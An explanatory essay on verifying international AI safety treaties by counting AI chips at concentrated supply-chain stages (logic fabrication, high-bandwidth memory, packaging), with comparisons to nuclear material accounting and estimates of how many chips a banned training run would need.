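# Using the concentrated supply of AI chips to verify AI safety agreements

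## What is to be verified, and who makes the chips

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors used to train and run large AI models. Very few firms can make the advanced ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates and packages nearly all of them, using memory from three suppliers and printing machines that only one Dutch company sells. In recent years researchers have asked whether inspectors could use this narrow supply to check compliance with an international agreement on AI safety. Inspectors would count the chips at the factory and track them afterwards, to gain some assurance that no state is secretly running a large AI project. No such agreement is in force, but there are proposals, including a few draft treaties, and experience from related fields such as export controls and nuclear material accounting.

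The promise that inspectors check could be as short as "nobody trains an AI model above a stated size without declaring it first." *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes such a rule in a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants a halt to the most advanced AI work. Under Article IV of the draft, a state would report every training run above a threshold (10²² FLOP in this version) before the run begins, and would open the training code and data to inspectors. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is usually measured by how many it uses. The draft sets its threshold in operations because they are fairly easy to define and measure. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what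 a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

Verifiers know about the runs that owners declare. Ruling out undeclared runs is harder, and for that a verifier needs something physical to look for. Data and algorithms are files, and an inspector cannot rule out that a copy of a file exists somewhere. Skilled people matter too, but they are hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how closely governments may watch them. That leaves computing power, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the reasons for choosing it that most later work repeats.

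Large clusters of AI chips are detectable. A system of eight H100s, the Nvidia chip the field uses as its standard unit, draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking. That implies a large building with a high-capacity grid connection and permits, though Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner might put the building underground or inside another industrial site. Single chips are harder to detect because one person can carry them, which is a good reason to count chips before they are dispersed.

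Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep everyone else from using it, for example by unplugging it. Governments have had trouble restricting access to ideas in this way. In the 1970s, the United States tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also describes computing power as excludable, and adds that this makes it contested as well as controllable, because some countries already enforce export controls on key hardware.

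Finally, inspectors can count chips and measure the speed of each type. The largest training run those chips could have supported is their number multiplied by their speed, the fraction of that speed achieved in real work, and the time available. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered tracking other resources instead, such as electricity or algorithms, but concluded that electricity has too many other uses and that stored algorithms take up too little space.

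### What a count of chips can establish

Baker and colleagues also broke the verifier's job into four subgoals. They chose them so that, if the verifier succeeds at all four, no large-scale use of AI chips can have broken the rules. (By large-scale they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months.) Each subgoal answers a different way of cheating:

1. **Declared uses are reported accurately.** A developer might declare a training run and lie about what went into it.
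2. **Declared uses comply with the rules.** A developer might describe a run truthfully and hope nobody notices that it lacked a required approval.
3. **Declared clusters have no hidden uses.** An operator might declare a data centre and then put part of it to work on something else.
4. **No undeclared clusters exist.** A state might keep a data centre, or a scattered collection of chips, that it never mentioned at all.

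The main purpose of counting chips is to rule out undeclared clusters. If a factory shipped 100,000 chips and inspectors find all 100,000 in declared buildings, none are left for a secret one. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of randomly sampled chips, from manufacture until destruction, for this purpose. Counting is also useful, to a lesser extent, inside declared data centres, because a verifier needs to know how many chips are there to check whether the reported work accounts for all the available chip-hours.

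Locating a data centre does not show what its chips compute. An accelerator answering customers' questions looks the same in its rack as one training a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues warn of "a large leap" between locating a data centre and knowing how its owner uses it, and nobody can yet determine that use reliably. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations if they adopted them today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

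A cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to beat, so by Baker and colleagues' reasoning a regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its least reliable part. Even a perfect chip count would therefore not be enough if inspectors had no idea what the declared chips were doing. Monitoring the declared chips, however cleverly, would also be of little use if there were undeclared chips in a warehouse.

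Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, distinguish between chips that have yet to be made and chips already in the world. If every new chip goes straight into a monitored building, the search for hidden clusters only has to cover chips that existed when the agreement began. They expect that tracking new chips would work with today's supply chain because so few firms are in it. They assessed only technical feasibility, leaving aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. Their premise about the supply chain can be tested against production data.

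### How an AI chip is made, and by whom

Nvidia designs the B300, a chip of its Blackwell generation, but other companies manufacture it. AMD, Google and Amazon compete with Nvidia in chip design, but Nvidia is far ahead. According to estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the share of all high-bandwidth memory used by Nvidia rose from roughly 45 per cent at the start of 2024 to over 75 per cent at the end of 2025. This is an imperfect measure of Nvidia's share of AI chips, because some chips carry more memory than others. Epoch AI does not yet track Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and several smaller designers.

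A factory turns the design into silicon by printing it onto wafers, layer by layer. The finest features of the most advanced chips call for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines. Developing them took decades and billions of dollars. Sastry and colleagues, however, mention an argument that a chipmaker could produce high-end chips without EUV, though significantly less efficiently.

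The printing yields the logic die, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. TSMC makes the logic die for the B300, and Epoch AI estimates that the company does about 90 per cent of all fabrication at advanced nodes (the newest generations of manufacturing process). A newer figure, from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), puts TSMC's share of the whole contract chipmaking market at a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. That market includes old and cheap kinds of chip, so the 90 per cent figure is a better guide to AI. The next largest companies in the broader market were Samsung, with 5.9 per cent, and SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, with 5.4 per cent, according to 蘇's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026).

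The memory comes from elsewhere. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. The B300 carries 288 gigabytes, more than double what Nvidia's earlier H200 had, and by the end of 2025 memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Three firms supply HBM. *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 SK Hynix had 50 per cent of revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung 15. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) treats this as a race between the two Korean firms, which is how it affects buyers, but it matters more to an inspector that there are still only three suppliers.

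TSMC then packages the logic die and memory stacks together. Its process, called CoWoS, sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows denser connections than ordinary packaging. TSMC controls essentially all CoWoS capacity and expanded it from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's model, TSMC fabricates the logic die about sixteen weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before.

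The last stage is server assembly, where manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta mount the chips on boards and build them into servers. Epoch AI's estimates only go as far as the finished chip, so they don't include shares for this stage. The supply chain starts to become less concentrated here, because many more companies do this kind of work.

TSMC also makes chips for most of Nvidia's competitors. AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 use its 3-nanometre process, while Google's previous TPU generation and Amazon's Trainium2 use its 5-nanometre process. Competition among these designers therefore has little effect on where inspectors would need to work, because TSMC still makes the chips if Google wins business from Nvidia. The exception is Huawei, whose chips come from China's own emerging supply chain.

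But AI takes up much more of some stages than others. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value in 2025. The figure for packaging is 80 to 85 per cent in its components explorer, after that year's expansion. The designers used only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production. The rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment, so an inspector who counted advanced wafers would mostly be counting wafers unrelated to the agreement. Scher and colleagues answer that the chips themselves are easy to tell apart, since an AI chip has a large amount of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

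### Few places to count, and the power to refuse

Sastry and colleagues set out most of this argument in February 2024, and credited Tim Hwang with pointing to the importance of computing power in 2018. The central fact, that TSMC does about 90 per cent of advanced fabrication, has barely changed since their paper. TSMC's position in contract chipmaking as a whole has become stronger. Sastry and colleagues cited a combined market share of 74.3 per cent for TSMC and Samsung, and TSMC now has nearly that much by itself.

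The bottlenecks in the supply chain have changed more. Sastry and colleagues gave the examples of TSMC's factories, ASML's machines, Nvidia's designs and the big cloud companies. By late 2024 the main limit on AI chip production was packaging, and during 2025 it became memory, which Epoch AI expects to stay scarce through 2027. Both stages serve AI almost exclusively, so they are better places for inspectors to count chips than the logic factories that dominated the early discussion.

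Concentration offers a verifier two separate benefits, which accounts of the subject often treat as one. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, argue in a single passage that the small number of plants makes it feasible both to monitor every chip and to halt production altogether. Sastry and colleagues had earlier separated the two, treating "visibility" as one capacity and the allocation of chips and the enforcement of rules as others. The two are worth keeping separate because they benefit different parties.

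Counting chips at TSMC's packaging plants would be useful to all parties to an agreement. If the United States and China signed one, each would want to know how many chips the other was acquiring, and inspectors at the plants could tell both of them. China might learn more than the United States would, because most of the chips that pass through those plants are for American designers. A count also needs the consent of fewer parties than it would if the industry were less concentrated, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board observed. Getting Taiwan's consent is awkward because Taiwan is not a party to most treaties, and Washington and Beijing dispute its status. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and open to inspection, much as it adheres to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a party.

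Whoever controls a stage of chip production can refuse to supply others. The direct control lies with companies, which have commercial aims. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cites supply-chain sources who see TSMC asserting its bargaining power more and more openly. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix to secure memory. Governments can also forbid companies from making a sale. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, states that had not joined would face a presumption of denial when they tried to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Scher and colleagues hope this would give those states a reason to join.

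Refusal also harms the party that refuses, and how much depends on the stage of production. The 3- and 5-nanometre processes brought in 61 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). Shutting those lines to stop AI chip production would also stop production of a great many phones. Withholding memory or packaging would do far less damage to third parties.

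Refusing to supply some buyers can also make the count less accurate, because buyers who expect a refusal buy early. Inspectors who arrive at the factory later will not find what has already shipped. In December 2024 Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers before new American export controls nearly closed that market. Epoch AI cannot attribute about 38 per cent of the world's HBM supply in that quarter to the four American designers, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling.

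## Deciding how many undeclared chips would matter

Any count of the world's AI chips will come up short. Some chips were stockpiled before inspectors arrived, others broke and were scrapped, and clerks will mistype a few serial numbers. So an agreement has to set in advance how many chips can be missing before inspectors treat the gap as a sign of cheating. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with plutonium and uranium, and have used numerical targets since the 1970s.

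### The target in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) starts from the amount of material needed for one bomb, which it calls a significant quantity. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, the amount is 8 kg. For uranium, the IAEA counts only the isotope uranium-235, and the amount is 25 kg in highly enriched uranium or 75 kg in low-enriched uranium, which a bomb-maker would have to enrich further. These figures allow for material lost in processing.

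They also depend on how skilled the bomb-maker is. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the NRDC, an American environmental group, that an unskilled maker would need 3 kg of plutonium for a one-kiloton bomb, and a very skilled maker would need 1 kg. By those estimates, the 8 kg limit is too high.

Inspectors need to discover a theft before the thief can build a bomb. The IAEA therefore considers how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components: seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA gave its inspectors one month to detect the removal of a significant quantity of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months if the material was in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched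 uranium. Inspectors could take longer in a state where the agency had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear work.

The agency sets targets for the detection probability, which is the chance that inspectors notice a real diversion, and the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that they report one that did not happen. In 2001 it planned its sampling around a detection probability of either 90 or 20 per cent, depending on the case, and usually kept false alarms to 5 per cent or less. The 2022 edition adds a middle level of 50 per cent and gives 1 per cent as an example of a false-alarm rate. Inspectors who investigate smaller discrepancies will catch more diversions but will also accuse more honest operators, unless the measurements improve.

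### Weighing plutonium and counting items

Nuclear inspectors look for missing material much as an auditor looks for missing money. They take the opening stock, add receipts, subtract shipments, and compare the result with what is there at the end of the period. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

A store that starts with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg should hold 110 kg. If a stocktake finds only 108 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg. Whether this is a concern depends on the form of the material. Inspectors can count fuel assemblies, so the MUF should be zero, and any other result means that something is wrong, even if only in the bookkeeping. Plutonium in solution or powder is bulk material, which the operator has to weigh, sample and analyse. Every quantity in the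 calculation then carries a measurement error, so a plant will have some MUF even if nothing has been diverted. The MUF is occasionally negative, meaning that the stocktake found more material than expected. The IAEA expects a typical error of 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant, 1 per cent at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and 25 per cent at a separate waste store.

An error of 1 per cent may sound small, but Marvin Miller of MIT showed in 1990 what it means at a large plant. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, went back over his calculation. Miller's example was the plant at Rokkasho in Japan, with a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The smallest loss that inspectors could expect to detect from its accounts is

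E = 3.29 × δ × A

where δ is the relative measurement error and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through between one stocktaking and the next. The 3.29 follows from a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a detection probability of 95 per cent. To keep false alarms that low, inspectors have to ignore any shortfall below 1.645 standard deviations. To be 95 per cent sure of noticing a real loss, they need it to exceed that alarm level by another 1.645.

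About 7,500 kg of plutonium would pass through Miller's plant each year. With a 1 per cent error and one stocktaking a year, E is 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. Stealing one significant quantity would shift the MUF by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The inspectors would have about a 6 per cent chance of raising the alarm, compared with 5 per cent if nobody had stolen anything.

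More frequent stocktaking would help, because less plutonium passes through between inventories. Miller found that weekly inventories would make a sudden loss of 8 kg detectable. But a physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, according to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014). The IAEA had meanwhile adopted a weaker goal, based on what its instruments could detect. Lyman could find no mention of that goal in the agency's 1991 criteria or its 2001 glossary. Some people took its disappearance as a tightening of standards, but he thought it might equally be a way to hide how poorly the accounts performed. The 2022 glossary still lists an expected error of 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing. Rokkasho is still unfinished after repeated postponements, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power,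 but headwinds remain* (2026).

A smaller Japanese plant, at Tokai, ran into this problem. It made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium powders, and after it opened in 1988, some of the powder stuck to the insides of its glove boxes, the sealed chambers where technicians handle nuclear material. Officials had expected about 1.5 kg to stick in each of the 17 boxes, according to *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* (The Christian Science Monitor, May 1994). By May 1994, Lyman reports, the MUF had reached about 69 kg.

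The operator could measure the plutonium inside the boxes, but only with an error of about 15 per cent. Fifteen per cent of 69 kg is more than 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that a bomb's worth was missing. It wanted the operator to cut the boxes open. The operator resisted until an American pressure group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the dispute public. The clean-up then took until November 1996, cost $100 million, and brought the MUF below 10 kg.

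Even critics of Japan's nuclear programme doubted that any plutonium had left the building, but the discrepancy became a diplomatic problem because nobody could prove that it was honest. One of those critics, Jinzaburo Takagi, told The Christian Science Monitor that other countries could still suspect a diversion if the IAEA could not locate the material. Within weeks North Korea, itself under suspicion, accused the agency of partiality, citing Tokai, in a statement that the agency later circulated as *INFCIRC/452* (1994).

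The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported that a separate reprocessing plant at Tokai had also accumulated a shortfall of 206 kg since it opened. Japan later attributed all but 59 kg to waste and radioactive decay, though Lyman doubted that anyone could measure the waste so precisely. Britain's Thorp plant had a real loss when a pipe leaked an estimated 190 kg of plutonium inside the plant. Its accountants noticed in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, although the deadline for detecting the loss of even 8 kg was one month.

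Chips can be counted individually, so their accounts should be free of measurement error, except early in manufacture, when the number of working chips from each wafer is uncertain. Once the chips are finished, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero.

In practice, chip counts won't match the records exactly, because chips fail, are sent for repair or are scrapped, and owners don't record all of this accurately. A nuclear operator who has diverted material can overstate what went to waste until the books balance. The glossary's term for such false entries is "MUF tuners". A data-centre owner could do the same by reporting 500 working chips as shredded, so inspectors would need to see the shredding, or at least the remains.

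### Converting a limit on training into a number of chips

The significant quantity for chips would be the number that could carry out a forbidden training run. It follows from the size of the run:

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

An H100 can perform 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 per cent utilisation, meaning that it achieves 40 per cent of this rated speed in real work, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. A 90-day training run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore needs about 325 chips, and one of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 325,000.

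Those are the lowest and highest sizes at which current treaty proposals would forbid training outright. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found numerical thresholds in four, all from 2025: Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table converts the four proposals' limits into H100s using the same assumptions, and it uses the chips' full rated speed for limits on a cluster's speed.

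| Proposal | Monitoring or licence above | H100s for 90 days | Ban above | H100s for 90 days | Ban on clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 3 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 | No limit given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No limit given | – | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | No limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) |
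| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) |

The bans differ by a factor of a thousand, so anyone asking whether inspectors could verify a treaty on AI needs to say which treaty. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would ban training at a tenth of that size.

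Limits on a cluster's speed can matter more than limits on the size of a training run. Under *A Narrow Path*, a secret cluster of 10,000 H100s would already be at the legal speed limit, although it would need almost eight years to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Inspectors enforcing that treaty should therefore worry about 10,000 missing chips. If they considered only the ban on training runs, they would not worry until thirty times as many were missing.

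Scher and colleagues also set a limit on cluster size, at 16 H100s, but exceeding it triggers monitoring rather than a ban. Sixteen H100s would take 18 days to reach the draft's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach the banned 10²⁴. A cluster just below the limit therefore poses little danger by itself, but twenty such clusters working together would be dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten expect training across distant sites to become easier as methods that need less communication between chips improve. The danger then depends on the total number of chips a state has hidden, wherever it keeps them.

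All of these figures depend on their assumptions, and 325 chips is a planning figure, like the IAEA's 8 kg. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does twice as fast, would halve the number of chips. But a real project also needs computing power for experiments and failed runs, which the formula leaves out.

The choice of 90 days matters more, because a cheat can use fewer chips by running them for longer. About 80 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and 975 could finish it in 30 days. If inspectors counted chips once a year, they would need to notice 80 missing. If they could reliably discover a loss within a month, any group smaller than 975 would still be training when they found out. More frequent checks therefore allow a less exact count, as Miller found with plutonium. But inspectors would still have to find the chips and stop the run, and its owner might keep a partly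 trained model.

### Why the number keeps falling

A given number of chips becomes more dangerous over time, unlike eight kilograms of plutonium, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. They measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to dangerous abilities, and the rate may have changed since. If it continued, a model that now takes 325,000 H100s to train would take about 10,000 in a little over three years, or in five years if the computation needed halved only once a year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become much harder to find below roughly 10,000 H100s.

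The faster chips are, the fewer an inspector has to find for the same amount of computation. Nvidia's B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so about 143,000 B300s can do the work of 325,000 H100s. A server with eight B300s is equivalent to 18 H100s, which exceeds Scher and colleagues' limit for monitoring. Inspectors therefore need to record each chip's type and count computing power in H100-equivalents.

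An agreement could keep the same limit and accept that it would permit more dangerous models each year as algorithms improved. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argued that the limit should ideally move so that it kept covering high-risk development. A treaty against dangerous abilities would have to lower its limit as those abilities came to need less computation. Domestic regulators, however, are under pressure to raise their thresholds. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European one to 10²⁶ FLOP, since the computation used for the largest models has been doubling roughly every six months, and regulators who want to single out those models have to keep up with their growth. It would therefore be a mistake to copy a threshold from domestic regulation into a treaty, or the reverse.

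A lower limit demands a more accurate count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Treating these as H100s for simplicity, the numbers in the table correspond to the following shares of the stock:

| Size of banned run | H100s for 90 days | Share of 20.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 | 1.6% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | 0.016% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 | 0.0016% |

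At Miller's reprocessing plant, one significant quantity was about 0.1 per cent of the plutonium that passed through in a year. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would allow a larger error, since inspectors could miss one chip in a hundred without missing enough for a forbidden run. Under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, they could miss only about one chip in 62,000. As factories ship more chips, the same 325 chips become a smaller share of the total. If the world's stock doubles while the number needed for a forbidden run halves, the count has to become four times as accurate.

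If one record in a thousand were wrong for innocent reasons, about 20,000 chips would be in doubt. Inspectors looking for 325,000 undeclared chips could set that discrepancy aside, but if they were looking for 325, the innocent errors would be more than sixty times the size of the target, and inspectors would have to investigate nearly all of them. The same problem arose at Tokai, where the discrepancy came from powder rather than clerical errors.

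Experts on nuclear safeguards disagree about how many false alarms to accept. Kuperman and colleagues warned that operators who hear too many may start to ignore them, or even switch off the detection system. Lyman had argued earlier that, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the public would accept more false alarms in return for better detection, and he gave airport passengers as an example. But passengers have little choice, while a state that is repeatedly accused over mislaid chips can leave the agreement. If records are inaccurate, a more sensitive alarm would mostly detect record-keeping errors. For low limits, it is therefore better to reduce the errors themselves by checking serial numbers at each transfer and witnessing the destruction of scrapped chips.

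### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Plutonium emits neutrons and gamma rays, which let inspectors check a container's contents without opening it, and its heat gives a measure of how much is there. Swabs can also pick up traces of nuclear material. An AI chip in a crate emits nothing, and it leaves no residue in a building after someone removes it. A running chip gives off heat, but so does any other computer. Chip inspectors will therefore have to rely more on paperwork, and on looking at the chips themselves, than nuclear inspectors do.

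Chips are also reusable, unlike the plutonium in a bomb. A cluster that has finished one forbidden run can begin another the next day. A cheat also doesn't need to keep the chips permanently. The IAEA's glossary lists tricks that include borrowing material from another site for the length of an inspection. Chips would be easier to borrow than plutonium because they need no shielding, and their owner could run them in secret between visits and return them undamaged.

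Serial numbers are the best way to keep track of chips. An inspector who has recorded them at one data centre will recognise the same chips at the next, whereas one batch of plutonium solution can be passed off as another of the same composition. Inspectors can also investigate a particular missing chip by asking who had it last, which they can't do when a year's measurements show 8 kg of plutonium missing. Zero material unaccounted for (MUF) is therefore a reasonable aim for chips, though a cheater may copy a chip's label or put it on a dummy chip.

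But accurate accounts of declared material did not make the nuclear system safe. Baker found that early inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and that Iraq came close to a bomb despite being inspected. Governments then strengthened the system, and Baker knew of no major failure of the stronger system up to 2023. He concluded that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those states had managed in the nuclear case. But he was writing about industrial-scale training on thousands of specialised chips, so his conclusion better supports limits of 10²⁵ FLOP and above than a ban that someone could break with 325 chips.

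He also thought that states would probably accept less expense and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority at the time. Cost is one reason not to demand perfection. Ansari argues that verification hardware should reliably show signs of tampering, as the IAEA expects of its seals, but need not be tamper-proof. Similarly, inspectors do not need to account for every chip, as long as a state that removed enough chips for a forbidden run would have a high chance of being caught before the run finished. To judge that, they need to know how many chips there were to begin with, so serial numbers are most useful if someone records them before the chips leave the factory.

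## Counting chips where they are made

A register of serial numbers can't reveal chips that were never numbered. If a factory makes 110,000 AI chips and numbers only 100,000, the register will still look complete. Inspectors therefore need to compare the number of registered chips with the number of parts used in production. AI chips suit this check because each one requires a large logic die, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a place on a packaging line.

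### Keeping the accounts

Put together, existing proposals suggest a procedure with four steps:

1. Each state declares its plants for advanced logic, HBM and advanced packaging, and how much each can produce.
2. The plants keep running accounts. A logic plant records the wafers it starts, the wafers it finishes and the dies that pass their tests. A memory plant records finished stacks and their buyers. A packaging plant records the dies and stacks it receives, the chips it finishes and the ones that fail.
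3. Inspectors reconcile the accounts by checking that the dies and stacks that went into packaging match the chips and scrap that came out.
4. They visit the plants to see whether the accounts are true.

A state might leave a plant off its list. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that any plant able to make frontier AI chips today would be too large and complex to hide. Inspectors could also ask the makers of chipmaking machines where their machines went. They should ask about older machines as well as EUV ones. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that an older ASML model that China is allowed to buy can print 7-nanometre chips.

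Inspectors also need to know which wafers are for AI chips. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometre wafers than the four big American AI chip designers combined. Each chip design has its own set of masks, so inspectors could identify the masks for AI chips and log every wafer printed from them. They would also have to examine some of the other masks, in case someone had mislabelled one.

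Baker sketched what the visits might involve, as a hypothetical example, not a recommendation. Inspectors would check the plant against its declared design, fit instruments to the production line, and monitor what enters and leaves, including chipmaking machines and building materials. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds cameras, employee interviews and stock audits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests examining a sample of chips partway through production, which could also show whether they contain any security features the agreement requires.

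### Lining up the dates

The records of different plants will not match on any given day. Epoch AI puts the lag before shipping at about 16 weeks for logic and 8 for packaging, so an inspector checking chips that ship in week 40 should look at the logic plant's records for week 24 and the packaging plant's for week 32. The memory must arrive before packaging begins, so its delivery should be recorded by week 32.

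Comparing all the accounts for the same week would raise false alarms whenever production was growing. TSMC's packaging capacity nearly doubled during 2025. If chip output doubles in a year and chips ship 16 weeks after their dies are made, the dies made in any week are enough for about 24 per cent more chips than ship that week (2^(16/52) ≈ 1.24), even if everyone reports honestly.

The lags are also averages. In the methodology for its component data, Epoch AI allows 6 to 10 weeks for packaging and 8 to 16 for memory. It uses 10 weeks for logic there because it counts from the completion of the wafer. Outside analysts see mostly quarterly totals, so they have to accept some imprecision. Inspectors inside the plants could follow individual batches if every plant used the same definition of when a batch starts and finishes.

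Some chips sit in inventory before they are finished or sold. In January 2026 Nvidia held $8.8 billion of part-made products and another $8.8 billion of finished products it had not yet sold. Epoch AI also cites a Reuters report that the company held about 700,000 finished H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers whose purchases the US government had not yet approved. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so these chips could have completed two training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. A count based on sales would have missed all of them, so inspectors need to count stock at every stage, including dies waiting for packaging.

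### Checking one account against another

Suppose someone wants to hide 100,000 chips, each with eight memory stacks. If they delete the dies from the logic plant's records, the memory makers' records will still include the sale of 800,000 stacks, and the packaging line's records will still include 100,000 packages. To hide the chips, they would have to falsify all three sets of records by matching amounts.

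This protection is weakened because TSMC does both the fabrication and the packaging. Someone cheating inside TSMC, or a government that controlled it, could alter the fabrication and packaging accounts together. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron keep the memory accounts, so those are the independent check, and inspectors should get them directly from these companies.

Patel and colleagues used the same arithmetic to estimate Huawei's output. They calculated that China had obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips at roughly eight stacks each. They concluded that Huawei would run short of memory before logic dies. This method gives an upper limit on production without inspecting Huawei's factories, provided that the import estimate is right and the chips use HBM. A designer could avoid the count by using slower, ordinary memory, but Patel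 and colleagues consider such chips unsuitable for leading language models.

A plant could cheat more easily by overstating how many chips fail in packaging. When packaging fails, the plant throws away both the logic die and the memory attached to it. Epoch AI puts the success rate at 95 to 99 per cent for the mature version of TSMC's process, and somewhat lower for the newer version that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use. A plant that packaged two million chips and reported a success rate of 94 per cent instead of 99 could hide 100,000 chips and their 800,000 memory stacks. So the cross-check works only if inspectors can also verify what the plants report as scrap.

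### Yield and scrap

Scrap is a bigger problem in the logic plant, where failures are far more common. Epoch AI estimates that between 50 and 85 per cent of the dies on an advanced wafer pass their tests, with lower yields for larger dies, and AI chips have very large ones.

A batch of 10,000 wafers with 60 large dies each contains 600,000 dies. If the plant understates its yield by five percentage points, 30,000 working dies go unreported. At one H100-class die per chip, that would be about nine times the 3,250 chips needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The batch is under 2% of the 576,000 wafers that Epoch AI estimates TSMC finished on its 5-nanometre family of processes in the last quarter of 2025. The four big American designers used roughly 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025. At 60 dies per wafer, understating the yield on all of them by five points would leave about 1.2 million working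 dies unreported.

Nobody outside the plants knows the yield well enough to notice if a plant overstates its losses. Outside estimates disagree even about the number of wafers. For TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2025, Epoch AI's quarterly figures were 4 to 13 per cent higher than SemiAnalysis's. Inspecting the early stages of chip production is therefore like inspecting bulk nuclear material, because the inspector has to decide whether the reported loss is believable.

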